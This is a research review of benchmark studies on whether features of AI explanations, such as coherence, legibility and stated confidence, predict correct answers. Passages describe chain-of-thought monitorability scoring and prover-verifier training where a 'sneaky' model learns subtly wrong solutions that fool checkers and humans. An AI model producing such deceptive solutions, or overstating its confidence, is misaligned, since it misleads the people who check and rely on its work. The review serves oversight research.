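About 16 per cent of the right answers came with an error, but only two of those 24 errors were in the argument the answer depended on. Eight were in lines of thought the model abandoned or corrected, seven in side remarks, and seven in calculations where the mistake did not affect the result. In one of the two serious cases, the question was whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when a mute is fitted. The model answered "down", reasoning that the amplitude decreases, but amplitude is a different quantity. The frequency goes down because the mute adds mass.

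*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* tested 7- and 8-billion-parameter models and found far higher rates of flawed reasoning behind right answers than the physics study did. The rates averaged 51 per cent on science questions, 55 per cent on school mathematics and 68 per cent on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages. The gap between the two sets of models is probably real, but the studies define a flaw differently.

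All 130 physics solutions without an error had the right answer. This is almost true by definition, because a wrong answer to a well-posed question means that something went wrong in the solution. Validity is of limited use as a warning sign, because finding the errors took experts who could solve the problem and had the reference answer. Yeadon and colleagues also judged 16 of the 99 reference answers they reviewed closely to be wrong or physically defective, and they corrected or dropped those questions before counting.

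Automatic checks miss many errors. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, two checks together found fewer than half of the flawed steps in solutions with correct answers. AI judges are also more lenient when the answer is right. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), models graded solutions with invalid reasoning. When the final answer was right, the share given full marks ranged from 16.6 per cent (Claude Fable 5) to 74.8 per cent (OpenAI's o1). When the final answer was also wrong, no grader gave full marks to more than 2.6 per cent. The graders seem to overlook invalid reasoning when the answer is right, although some flaws behind right answers may be harder to see.

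Models sometimes give right answers with broken reasoning because they can produce the answer without working through the problem. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) studied solutions that jump to the right answer without a logical connection. When the model had to answer the same problems without writing any steps, the right answer was among its top candidates 83 per cent of the time.

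### What each check leaves untested

Neither a grounding check nor a coherence check tests whether the source is accurate. If the notice in the ferry example were last year's, the explanation that earned full marks for grounding would still earn them, but its answer could be wrong. Accurate evidence can also be incomplete, as in the explanation that took only accurate lines from the notice but ignored the winter timetable. Grounding is therefore most informative when the source is reliable and contains everything needed for the answer, as the passages in AdvHotpot did.

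A more basic limitation of coherence is that it hardly varies. Ye and Durrett found that 98.8 per cent of InstructGPT's E-SNLI explanations were consistent with the answer. Only three of the 250 explanations were inconsistent, while 95 of the answers were wrong, so a perfect check for inconsistency could have detected at most three errors. Yeadon and colleagues had annotators rate coherence in a pilot study and dropped the rating because 92.2 per cent of the judgements were the same.

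Wrong answers often have coherent explanations because the mistake comes early and the rest follows from it, as in Akimitsu's economics problems. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark that includes questions about images, reports the same pattern. The model sometimes matched part of a picture to a familiar device or type of curve too soon, then built a coherent but incorrect solution from that match.

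An inconsistent explanation is a useful warning that the answer may be wrong. On AdvHotpot, when the explanation came before the answer, 19 of the 22 inconsistent explanations accompanied wrong answers. But the other 76 wrong answers had consistent explanations, so answers with consistent explanations were correct only slightly more often than answers overall (67 versus 62 per cent).

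## Benchmark studies of comprehensibility

Explanations that are easy to follow may come with right answers more often, because a model whose reasoning has gone wrong may write a muddled explanation. But a strong model may reach the right answer while skipping steps that a reader needs. In the quiz tournament, Flesch reading ease did not predict correctness but GPT-4o's rating of transparency did, possibly because GPT-4o identified the right answers. Benchmark studies provide little evidence on whether comprehensibility predicts correctness, because most score it for another purpose and only on right answers.

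### Legibility and coverage

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) addresses whether a person could notice a harmful plan by reading a model's chain of thought. An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility and on coverage. Legibility is whether the person who asked the question could follow the text unaided, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer.

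The judge's instructions include scored examples about a right triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5. An explanation that names Pythagoras' theorem and works through the arithmetic gets 4 for both legibility and coverage. The same reasoning in German gets 4 for coverage but 0 for legibility, because the question was in English. "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" gets 4 for legibility but only 2 for coverage, because it doesn't show where the 25 comes from.

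Legibility does not depend on the quality of the reasoning. In another example, the model correctly reaches 5, then rejects it in favour of an invented "Newton's law of triangles" that gives 2.92. This chain of thought gets full marks for both properties if the final answer is 5, but no score if it is 6, because the judge scores only correctly solved tasks.

Emmons and colleagues exclude wrong answers because hard questions sometimes seem to make a model's reasoning inconsistent or cause it to break off. Including these cases would make the score depend partly on the model's ability. Their reason suggests that wrong answers tend to have less legible reasoning, but they did not measure this.

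On difficult benchmarks, the five models tested averaged between 97 and 100 per cent of the maximum for legibility and between 95 and 99 per cent for coverage. Whether legibility predicts correctness depends on the scores wrong answers would get. If 98 per cent of right answers got full marks for legibility, the AUROC for full marks would be 0.5 if 98 per cent of wrong answers also got them, and 0.69 if only 60 per cent did.

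Human ratings can have a similar limitation. In *Distilling Counterfactual Reasoning from Language to Vision* (2025), two specialists rated the readability of explanations from 0 to 5 and were told not to judge the final answer. The top score required both logical coherence and fluent writing, so the rating combines two properties that may predict correctness differently.

### Explanations that a weaker model can use

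Instead of asking a judge for an opinion, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested whether a weaker model could make use of a reasoning trace:

1. They took a trace from a large model that had solved the problem.
2. They gave a small model, Phi-3-Mini or Llama-3.2-1B, the first few steps and let it finish the problem.
3. They repeated this with longer and longer portions of the trace.
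4. The score, which they call transfer utility, is the small model's average accuracy across all the portions.

The study used 84,396 traces from 12 openly available models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic questions from law-school admission tests. More accurate models tended to have lower transfer scores, with a rank correlation of −0.39, or −0.37 after adjustment for length. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model at 81 per cent, ranked 11th for transfer, while OpenReasoning-32B ranked second with an accuracy of 58 per cent.

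The pattern has large exceptions, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which ranked third for accuracy and first for transfer. Across the 12 models, the overall ranks for accuracy and transfer have a correlation of only about −0.17, so the published figure of −0.39 probably treats each model's result on each dataset as a separate point. The published 95 per cent interval, −0.42 to −0.36, is too narrow to apply to models in general. With 12 independent models, the interval around −0.39 would run from about −0.8 to 0.2.

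Even a strong correlation between models would not show whether a clear explanation is more likely to be right than an unclear one. In this invented example, two models each answer 100 questions:

| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Right, clear explanation | 40 | 45 |
| Right, unclear explanation | 40 | 5 |
| Wrong, clear explanation | 4 | 30 |
| Wrong, unclear explanation | 16 | 20 |
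| Share of explanations that are clear | 44% | 75% |
| Share right when clear | 91% | 60% |
| Share right when unclear | 71% | 20% |

The strong model writes fewer clear explanations, but for both models, an answer is more likely to be correct when its explanation is clear. Comparing only the two models' overall accuracy and clarity would suggest the opposite. The transfer scores can't be used to tell which pattern holds within a model, because Roytburg and colleagues calculated them only on problems that all the large models had solved.

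Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) found in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* that one model's chain of thought often leads other models to the same answer. This tests whether models agree, and they can agree on a wrong answer, so a wrong explanation might also transfer well.

Roytburg and colleagues did use wrong answers in a second experiment, in which small models judged whether a trace was correct. The large models had made some of the errors themselves, and the researchers had planted the others. When the small models flagged an error in mathematics, they were more often right if the trace came from a model with a high transfer score. The rank correlation was 0.90 for planted errors and 0.87 for natural ones, but adjusting for length lowered these to 0.84 and 0.48. On graduate-level science, no correlation remained after that adjustment, probably because the small models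 lacked the scientific knowledge to check the facts. Comprehensibility may therefore help a capable checker find mistakes, even if it doesn't itself indicate that the answer is right.

### Training models to be easy to check

The idea of using a weaker model as the reader goes back to an OpenAI experiment on school mathematics with GPT-4-family models, reported in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first trained a model only to get right answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People with 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate, especially on questions that the model could not reliably solve.

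Kirchner and colleagues then trained a model against a much smaller one, the verifier, which learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The larger model was rewarded for solutions that the verifier accepted, which had to be right in its "helpful" role and wrong in its "sneaky" role. Over several rounds, people became better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones, whose flaws grew subtler. The same training method can therefore produce wrong solutions that are hard to tell from right ones, although the researchers warn that the human study of sneaky solutions had design flaws.

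Making solutions easier to check lowered accuracy, an effect Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". The helpful model reached about 60 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for the model trained only on correctness, according to Kim and Lee (2026) in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. To reduce this loss, they use one model to solve the problem and a second, the translator, to rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check while keeping the answer.

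In a test with a small Llama 2 model that solved only 9.6 per cent of the problems before training, the solver reached 57.0 per cent accuracy and the translator 56.9 per cent. A model trained in roughly the original way reached 22.3 per cent. Kim and Lee note that this last figure may be low partly because that model had to write its proof without reasoning first. They observed that the translated solutions became shorter and more structured, but did not test them on people.

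A translator could also make comprehensibility a weaker sign of correctness. About 43 per cent of the translated solutions still have wrong answers, and if the translator makes these as readable as the correct ones, readability can't help a reader tell them apart. The training is meant to let a verifier detect the mistakes, which doesn't necessarily make wrong solutions harder to read.

### Readable steps with unclear roles

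A reader may understand every sentence of an explanation without knowing which ones affected the model's answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured a step's importance by how much it changed the chance that the model would end with the answer it actually gave. They estimated that chance by having the model complete its response 50 times from each point in the reasoning.

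The wording of a reasoning step can reveal little about its effect. In one geometry problem, two steps both begin "Alternatively, maybe" and look for an error. The first left the model's chance of reaching the final answer unchanged, while the second led the model to find a sign error in the position of a point and raised that chance from about 52 to 94 per cent.

Du and colleagues counted a step as consequential if they were confident that it changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2 per cent of steps qualified in the responses used for their main test, which came from a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. They then trained other models to find these steps from the text alone. The table shows how many of the 0.5 per cent of steps ranked most important were consequential, on held-out questions from the same benchmarks. The last column is an estimate of the best possible result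 given the noise in the measurements.

| Final answer | Ranked steps that were consequential | Estimated limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 55–60% | about 61% |
| Right | 8–16% | 72% |

The trained models came close to the limit when the answer was wrong but fell far short of it when the answer was right. Du and colleagues caution that part of this difference may be spurious, because the consequential step in a wrong response is often the one that states the final answer, which is easy to find. An obvious mistake may also be easier to recognise than a key insight.

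The comparison uses an answer key to sort responses, so readers without the key can't tell which row applies and can't use the result to predict correctness. The result also doesn't show that a response with an easily spotted turning point is more likely to be wrong.

People also struggle to see how steps depend on each other. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) showed 80 people AI reasoning about school mathematics problems. For each marked sentence, participants chose which of four earlier sentences would change it if removed. They were right 29 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. In one case, the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", not on the sentence that gave the distance. The models solved every problem in the study, so participants were misreading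 reasoning that led to correct answers.

### Whose comprehension

The same model's explanations can look clear or unclear depending on who reads them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 99 per cent for legibility with the AI judge used by Emmons and colleagues, and came third of 12 for transfer to weaker models in the tests by Roytburg and colleagues. But human readers rated its reasoning much lower. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) had 100 people rate four kinds of explanation, 25 people per kind. R1's raw traces scored only 3.46 out of 5 for whether readers could follow each step without confusion. Summaries of the same traces scored 4.54, and short explanations that a program assembled from the relevant facts scored 4.84.

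The three studies used different questions, so their scores are not directly comparable. But an AI judge can evidently rate text as easy to follow when people find it tiring to read. Participants also rated R1's traces as the most demanding and frustrating to read.

Bhambri and colleagues also trained four small models on the different kinds of explanation. R1's traces gave the highest accuracy for three of the four, while the program's explanations, which people found easiest to follow, were among the least useful for training. All the R1 traces in the training data had correct answers, so this experiment compares styles of explanation and doesn't test whether clearer explanations are more often correct.

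### Comparisons of right and wrong answers

Few studies compare right and wrong answers directly, and those that do tend to measure something only loosely related to comprehensibility. In *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, Gwak, Son and Kim (2025) drew on the theory that listeners follow speech best when information arrives at an even rate. They calculated the model's uncertainty about its next words at each step of a reasoning trace, then counted sudden jumps in uncertainty between neighbouring steps.

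They sampled five traces per question and compared the accuracy of the smoothest with that of the most uneven. Across three models and four mathematics benchmarks, the smoothest traces were more accurate in 10 of 12 comparisons and tied in the other two. The largest difference was for a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, where the smoothest traces were 53 per cent accurate and the most uneven were 27 per cent accurate. For the stronger Qwen3-8B, the figures on the same problems were 69 and 63 per cent. Differences in question difficulty can't explain the result, because the traces answer the same questions.

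Evenness over the whole trace predicted correctness less well than the count of jumps did. Gwak and colleagues conclude that successful reasoning is uneven overall, but the less even traces were more accurate in only 7 of the 12 comparisons. Both measures are calculated from the model's probabilities, so they may reflect the model's uncertainty more than a reader's effort. The count of jumps can also rise with trace length.

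*From Stories to Features* (2026) compared correct and incorrect reasoning by Qwen3-8B on 198 science and 500 mathematics questions, using patterns in the model's internal activity that represent particular concepts. Correct reasoning more closely matched the patterns for "transparent chain-of-thought" and "keeping track of intermediate results", while incorrect reasoning was closer to those for "planning" and "honest admission of not knowing". These were among the eight largest differences found. The comparison doesn't separate clarity from question difficulty, and readers can't see a model's internal activity.

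Researchers could run a more direct test with existing tools. Emmons and colleagues have published their judge's full instructions. If researchers removed the rule that excludes wrong answers, they could use the same rubric to score right and wrong explanations of the same questions. They could then check whether the judge's legibility scores match ratings from people who can't solve the questions themselves.

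## Benchmark studies of stated confidence

Stated confidence is easier to test than comprehensibility. A researcher can ask a model to rate its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, then check whether right answers get higher ratings than wrong ones. In most recent studies they do, but the difference ranges from negligible to large, depending on the model, the subject and how the researcher asks for the rating.

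### Four ways to measure confidence

The most direct way to get a model's confidence is to ask for a number, and the wording of the request somewhat affects how well that number predicts correctness. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* compared several prompts on three open reasoning models. On mathematics, a plain request gave an AUROC of 0.73, while a prompt that steered the models to reflect on their certainty gave 0.69.

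Models can also express confidence in words, either by picking from labels such as "very confident" and "uncertain" or by writing "probably" or "might" unprompted in an explanation. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) provides a large set of hedging expressions with confidence scores from human annotators, and a small program that converts hedges into numbers.

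A third measure comes from inside the model. Language models write in pieces called tokens and give every possible next token a score. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can convert the scores *s* of the option letters into probabilities:

*pᵢ* = exp(*sᵢ* ÷ *T*) ÷ Σ exp(*sⱼ* ÷ *T*).

A higher *T* brings the probabilities closer together. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) used a separate batch of questions to choose a *T* that would calibrate the probabilities.

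The last measure is agreement, the share of answers that match the most common one when a model is asked the same question several times. Seven matching answers out of ten give 0.7. Agreement misleads when a question has several right answers. A model that knows every Nordic capital might give a different one each time it is asked to name one. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) found that as the number of right answers grew, accuracy rose but measured confidence fell.

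Someone reading an explanation sees only the stated confidence and the words. Token probabilities and agreement help measure how much information the stated confidence leaves out, although long reasoning affects them too. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images and found that reasoning usually made token probabilities worse calibrated but improved the calibration of agreement in all 16 comparisons.

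Researchers have asked models to state their confidence since at least 2022. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) credits two 2022 papers, by Kadavath and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues, with showing that models can state calibrated confidence when prompted appropriately. It also cites a 2023 study by Miao Xiong and colleagues, which found that models were often overconfident. Early AUROCs were low. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) quotes 0.513 for GPT-3 and 0.627 for GPT-4.

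### Calibrated but useless

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, gets 900 right and states 90 per cent confidence every time. Its stated confidence is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help find the errors, like the constant 60 per cent in the grounding example. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) give this kind of case as their reason for reporting AUROC as well as calibration error. The table compares such a model, A, with two invented models that are also right 90 per cent of the time.

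| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence on 800 answers, 760 of them right | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Confidence on the other 200, 140 of them right | 90% | 70% | 95% |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Brier score | 0.090 | 0.080 | 0.095 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Errors found by checking the 200 least confident answers | about 20 | 60 | 60 |

Someone with time to check 200 answers would find three times as many errors with B or C as with A. Model C is overconfident and has a slightly worse Brier score than A, but its confidence scores are as useful as B's for finding errors. They would still mislead a reader who sees a single answer from C and doesn't know its record, because C's answers with 95 per cent confidence are right only 70 per cent of the time.

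### Results on recent models

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) is the broadest test. It asked 33 models for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 on up to 1,500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers 57 subjects. AUROC ranged from 0.50 for the very small Gemma 3 1B to 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 scored 0.65, compared with 0.80 for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss-120B. In the first version of the paper, GPT-oss-120B scored 0.53 because a program entered a confidence of 50 whenever it couldn't find a number in the response, which happened for 980 of the model's 1,500 answers.

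The highest AUROC, 0.92 for GPT-5, comes from a much smaller test of 108 medical questions in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), which also reports 0.79 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.64 for GPT-5-nano. GPT-5 got only six questions wrong (94.4 per cent accuracy) and GPT-4.1-mini only four, so both of their AUROCs are based on very few errors.

| Study | Models | Questions | AUROC of stated confidence |
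|---|---|---|---|
| Cacioli | 33, from eight families | MMLU | 0.50–0.81 |
| *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* | 3 open reasoning models | Mathematics; science; humanities | 0.71; 0.74; 0.69 |
| Kumaran | 8, of which 4 reason before answering | Four benchmarks of varying difficulty | 0.51–0.77 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics; other subjects | 0.72; 0.66 |
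| *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* | 4 GPT models | 108 medical questions | 0.64–0.92 |

Most of these values fall between 0.6 and 0.8, so a right answer usually has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, but there are many exceptions.

Calibration varies even more. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.34 on mathematics and 0.47 on other subjects, nearly all of it from overconfidence. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found average stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, so the models must have answered most of the questions wrong. *BAS* (2026) reports an ECE near zero for large models on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, but even the best models were severely overconfident in harder settings.

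ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 commercial models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and scored them with the Brier score. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, both at 0.103. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four options and always stating 25 per cent. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models in the test.

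The paper treats the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but the score also depends on the base rate of correct answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7 per cent of the time, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7 per cent confidence on every question, which would not have distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question was right 70.5 per cent of the time and scored 0.105, whereas stating 70.5 per cent on every question would have scored 0.208. Gemini's actual Brier score was almost equal to the volunteer's, so the volunteer's confidence improved more on the constant strategy and was considerably more informative.

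A newer model can also gain AUROC without stating lower confidence when it is wrong. Cacioli examined questions that an older model had got wrong with at least 70 per cent confidence. AUROC rose from 0.57 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.77 for Gemma 4 31B, mainly because the newer model answered 83 per cent of those questions correctly. Its stated confidence still averaged 91 per cent on its 32 new errors. From Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.5, by contrast, average confidence on errors that both models made fell from 89 to 81 per cent.

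### What the number tracks

Kumaran's experiment suggests that a model's stated confidence is a better predictor of whether it will stand by its answer than of whether the answer is correct. Each model first answered a question and rated its confidence. In a separate step, it was shown its answer and chose between giving it to a user and responding "I don't know". Across all models and benchmarks, the AUROC of stated confidence was on average 0.16 higher for predicting this choice than for predicting correctness.

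If the model simply withholds answers below some level of confidence, its confidence will be a better predictor of whether it answers than of whether the answer is correct, so this difference alone would prove little. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. In the four models that answered without reasoning first, the remainder still predicted whether the model answered (median AUROC 0.64), but it predicted correctness no better than chance (median 0.49). For these models, stated confidence added almost no information about correctness beyond the token probabilities.

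That result only partly holds for reasoning models, whose stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probability in four of seven comparisons. By the time such a model writes its answer, its reasoning has largely determined the answer letter, so that letter's probability captures only part of the uncertainty.

A model's stated confidence also depends on whether the prompt presents the answer as the user's or the model's own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) had models rate their confidence in each of the four options to a question in turn. Since only one option can be right, the four ratings should add up to 100 per cent. They added up to between 135 and 243 per cent when the prompt presented each option as the user's answer, and between 198 and 315 per cent when it presented each as the model's own.

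### Subject and difficulty

In Cacioli's tests, stated confidence worked best on applied and professional subjects, with an average AUROC of 0.75, and worst on formal reasoning (0.655) and natural science (0.66). *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* found a different order. Mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro (0.79) were among the best, along with engineering and business, and law was the worst (0.57).

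The studies may disagree about mathematics partly because Cacioli didn't prompt the models to reason, while the other study allowed very long reasoning before the answer. A model that works through a calculation may find signs of an error, such as a result that fails a check, and lower its confidence. The studies also used different models. The ranking of subjects within a single model is mostly noise. When Cacioli split the questions into random halves, a model's subject profile in one half had a median correlation of only 0.16 with its profile in the other.

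Harder subjects do not necessarily have lower AUROCs. In Cacioli's data, applied subjects had the lowest average accuracy, at 83 per cent, but the highest AUROC. Difficulty harms calibration more, because stated confidence falls less than accuracy as questions get harder. Wang and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3-8B that they had already trained for calibration on two mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy was 39.1 per cent lower on the harder benchmark, but average confidence was only 9.7 per cent lower.

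Models can also be underconfident. ffrench-Constant and colleagues included questions that nobody could answer without having been present, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The stronger models usually stated 25 per cent confidence, which is appropriate for a pure guess, but they were right far more often than that. Perhaps some of the wrong options were easy to rule out.

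### The Arabic medical questions

In *Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks* (February 2026), Abouzahir, Ma and colleagues report that higher stated confidence went with lower accuracy. They tested open models on MedAraBench, a set of Arabic medical exam questions with four to six options, and on a machine translation of them into English. The correlation between stated confidence and accuracy was −0.56 in Arabic and −0.50 in English. They conclude that stated confidence reflects fluency rather than medical correctness, though they did not measure fluency.

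How to interpret these correlations depends on what each data point represents, which the paper does not specify. If each point were a single answer, a correlation of −0.56 would correspond to an AUROC of roughly 0.17, assuming bell-shaped scores and about half the answers correct. Stated confidence would then predict correctness more strongly than in most other studies, but in reverse, with higher confidence going with wrong answers. None of the 33 models in the MMLU test had a result close to this.

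The correlation more likely compares averages, perhaps one per model. The analysis covered five models, whose accuracy on the Arabic questions ranged from 34 to 62 per cent in the main test. With five points, the 95 per cent interval around −0.56 runs from about −0.97 to 0.64, so the true relationship could be positive. As with clarity and accuracy, even a reliable negative correlation between models could occur alongside a positive one within each model.

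The prompt also put stated confidence at a disadvantage. It required exactly two lines, the confidence and then the answer, and allowed no explanation. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that the position of a confidence statement determines what information it can draw on. The models had to rate an answer they had not yet written, without any reasoning to base the rating on.

### Training models to state calibrated confidence

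Developers can reward a model for accurate confidence as well as for right answers. In RLCR, one of the methods that Wang and colleagues compare, the reward for a response is

*R* = *z* − (*c* − *z*)²,

where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. A right answer at 0.9 earns 0.99. A wrong answer costs 0.81 at a confidence of 0.9 but only 0.04 at 0.2. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected penalty is *p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*², which is smallest when *c* = *p*. The model therefore earns most by stating the true probability.

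In practice, the training has trouble reaching that point because it can only reinforce numbers that the model actually produces. Before training, fewer than 5 per cent of responses from the three models that Wang and colleagues examined had a confidence below 0.5. They show that the push towards or away from a given number is

*πᵢ*(*uᵢ* − *J*),

where *πᵢ* is how often the model states that number, *uᵢ* the expected reward for it and *J* the average reward. If a model states 30 per cent confidence once in a thousand responses, training will barely change how often it does so, however appropriate 30 per cent would be.

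Their remedy, CalibSFT, first trains the model on examples with a wide range of confidence values. The model attempts each question 50 times, and the target confidence for each response is the average of the model's success rate on that question and the response's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the model succeeds on 40 per cent of its attempts, a right answer gets a target of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.2. The training set contains the same number of examples for each target value.

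All the training used mathematics problems. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on eight mathematics benchmarks and eight others covering general knowledge, reading and reasoning.

| Training | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
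| RLCR only | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.18 |

The gains partly hold on new tasks. RLCR raised AUROC by 0.10 on mathematics and by 0.04 on the new tasks, where an ECE of 0.31 is still poor. CalibSFT alone nearly halved ECE on the new tasks but lowered AUROC, so the model became less overconfident but worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Four other reward methods, used without CalibSFT, changed AUROC on the new tasks by between −0.04 and +0.04.

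Wang and colleagues write that AUROC did not improve during RLCR training because the model kept using a few high confidence values, but in their final results AUROC is clearly higher than for the untrained model. Other researchers have also found that RLCR produces few distinct confidence values. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026), giving more confident answers more weight in a vote among one model's attempts slightly lowered accuracy for a model trained with RLCR, but raised it by 1.5 percentage points for a model trained with the paper's own method.

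*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that, after calibration training, most of a model's remaining errors came with low confidence. Readers would benefit from this change if it also holds for their own questions.

### Choosing between models

A confidence score can work well within each of two models and still be useless for choosing between them. Suppose that two invented models each give 200 answers:

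| | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model D, states 80% | 100 | 95 | 95% |
| Model D, states 60% | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Model E, states 99% | 100 | 85 | 85% |
| Model E, states 90% | 100 | 45 | 45% |

Within each model, answers with higher stated confidence are more often correct, and the AUROC is 0.72 for both. When the 400 answers are pooled, the AUROC drops to 0.49, because every confidence score from model E is higher than any from model D, although E is less accurate. Anyone who picks the more confident answer will therefore always pick E's and be right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 82.5 per cent for always picking D's.

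The remedy is to replace each stated confidence with how often that model is right when it states that confidence. A 60 from D then counts as 70 per cent and a 99 from E as 85 per cent, so E's answer is chosen in that case and D's in the others. If each model's confidence is unrelated to the other's confidence and accuracy, the chosen answer is right about 86 per cent of the time. But this method requires marked answers from each model on similar questions, which a person comparing two chatbots doesn't have. The players in the quiz tournament had the same difficulty when they compared the stated confidence of two AI teammates.

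*Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) examined cases in which only one of two models, GPT-4o-mini or Phi, had the right answer. The confidence scores came from token probabilities instead of stated numbers. Without adjustment, they often failed to show which model was right. Even after one form of recalibration, GPT-4o-mini's scores were much lower than Phi's in cases where GPT-4o-mini was right.

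Better methods of choosing among or combining several models' answers help modestly. *Uncertainty-Aware Answer Selection for Improved Reasoning in Multi-LLM Systems* (Agrawal, Aralikatti and colleagues, 2025) uses a calibrated score based on token probabilities to choose among the answers, and reports improvements of about 3 to 5 per cent on three benchmarks. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) combines the stated probabilities of three leading models using Cooke weighting, a method for pooling expert judgements. On MMLU-Pro, this was the most accurate way of combining them, but the best single model was still slightly more accurate.

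### Words and numbers together

Models can convey different levels of confidence in words and in numbers. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model expressed certainty in 14 per cent of cases when it answered in words and in 80 per cent when it gave a number.

Numbers can still be better than words for ranking answers, because they allow finer distinctions. For Qwen3-8B after RLCR training, Wang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.74 on mathematics when the model chose among "low", "medium" and "high", and 0.82 when it stated a probability. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) took 16 answers per question from GPT-4.1-nano and weighted each answer's vote by its confidence. Scores from 0 to 10 worked better than three verbal labels, and both worked better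 than an unweighted vote.

The hedges that models write without prompting are less informative about whether an answer is correct. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and in one missing a key detail, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" without the chief's name. Hedged answers were wrong 64 per cent of the time and unhedged answers 40 per cent, but 75 per cent of wrong answers had no hedge. Hedging predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.56. When the models answered an incomplete question instead of asking for the missing detail, they mentioned the gap or stated an assumption only 6 per cent of the time.

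None of these studies directly tests whether agreement between the words and the number adds information. Agreement predicted correctness in the quiz tournament, but this may mostly have reflected the number. The results from Sadi and colleagues make that more plausible, since most of the answers they collected had no hedge.

Kumaran comes closest to an answer by entering a verbal label, a number and token probability into one regression for the models that answered without reasoning first. The label and the number together added little to token probability in predicting correctness, with a median unique share of 2 per cent of the explained variation. Readers don't have token probabilities, so the useful test for them would start with a regression that already contains the stated number and check whether it improves after adding the explanation's hedges, and then the match between the hedges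 and the number.

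## Comparing several answers to the same question

In the tests by Sadi and colleagues, hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones. This may be only because models hedge more on hard questions, which they also get wrong more often. The result therefore does not show that a hedged answer is less likely to be right than an unhedged answer to the same question.

Suppose a model gives 200 answers to easy questions and 200 to hard ones. Whether or not it hedges, 90 per cent of its answers to easy questions and 30 per cent of its answers to hard ones are correct. It hedges far more often on the hard questions.

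| | Answers | Right | Share right |
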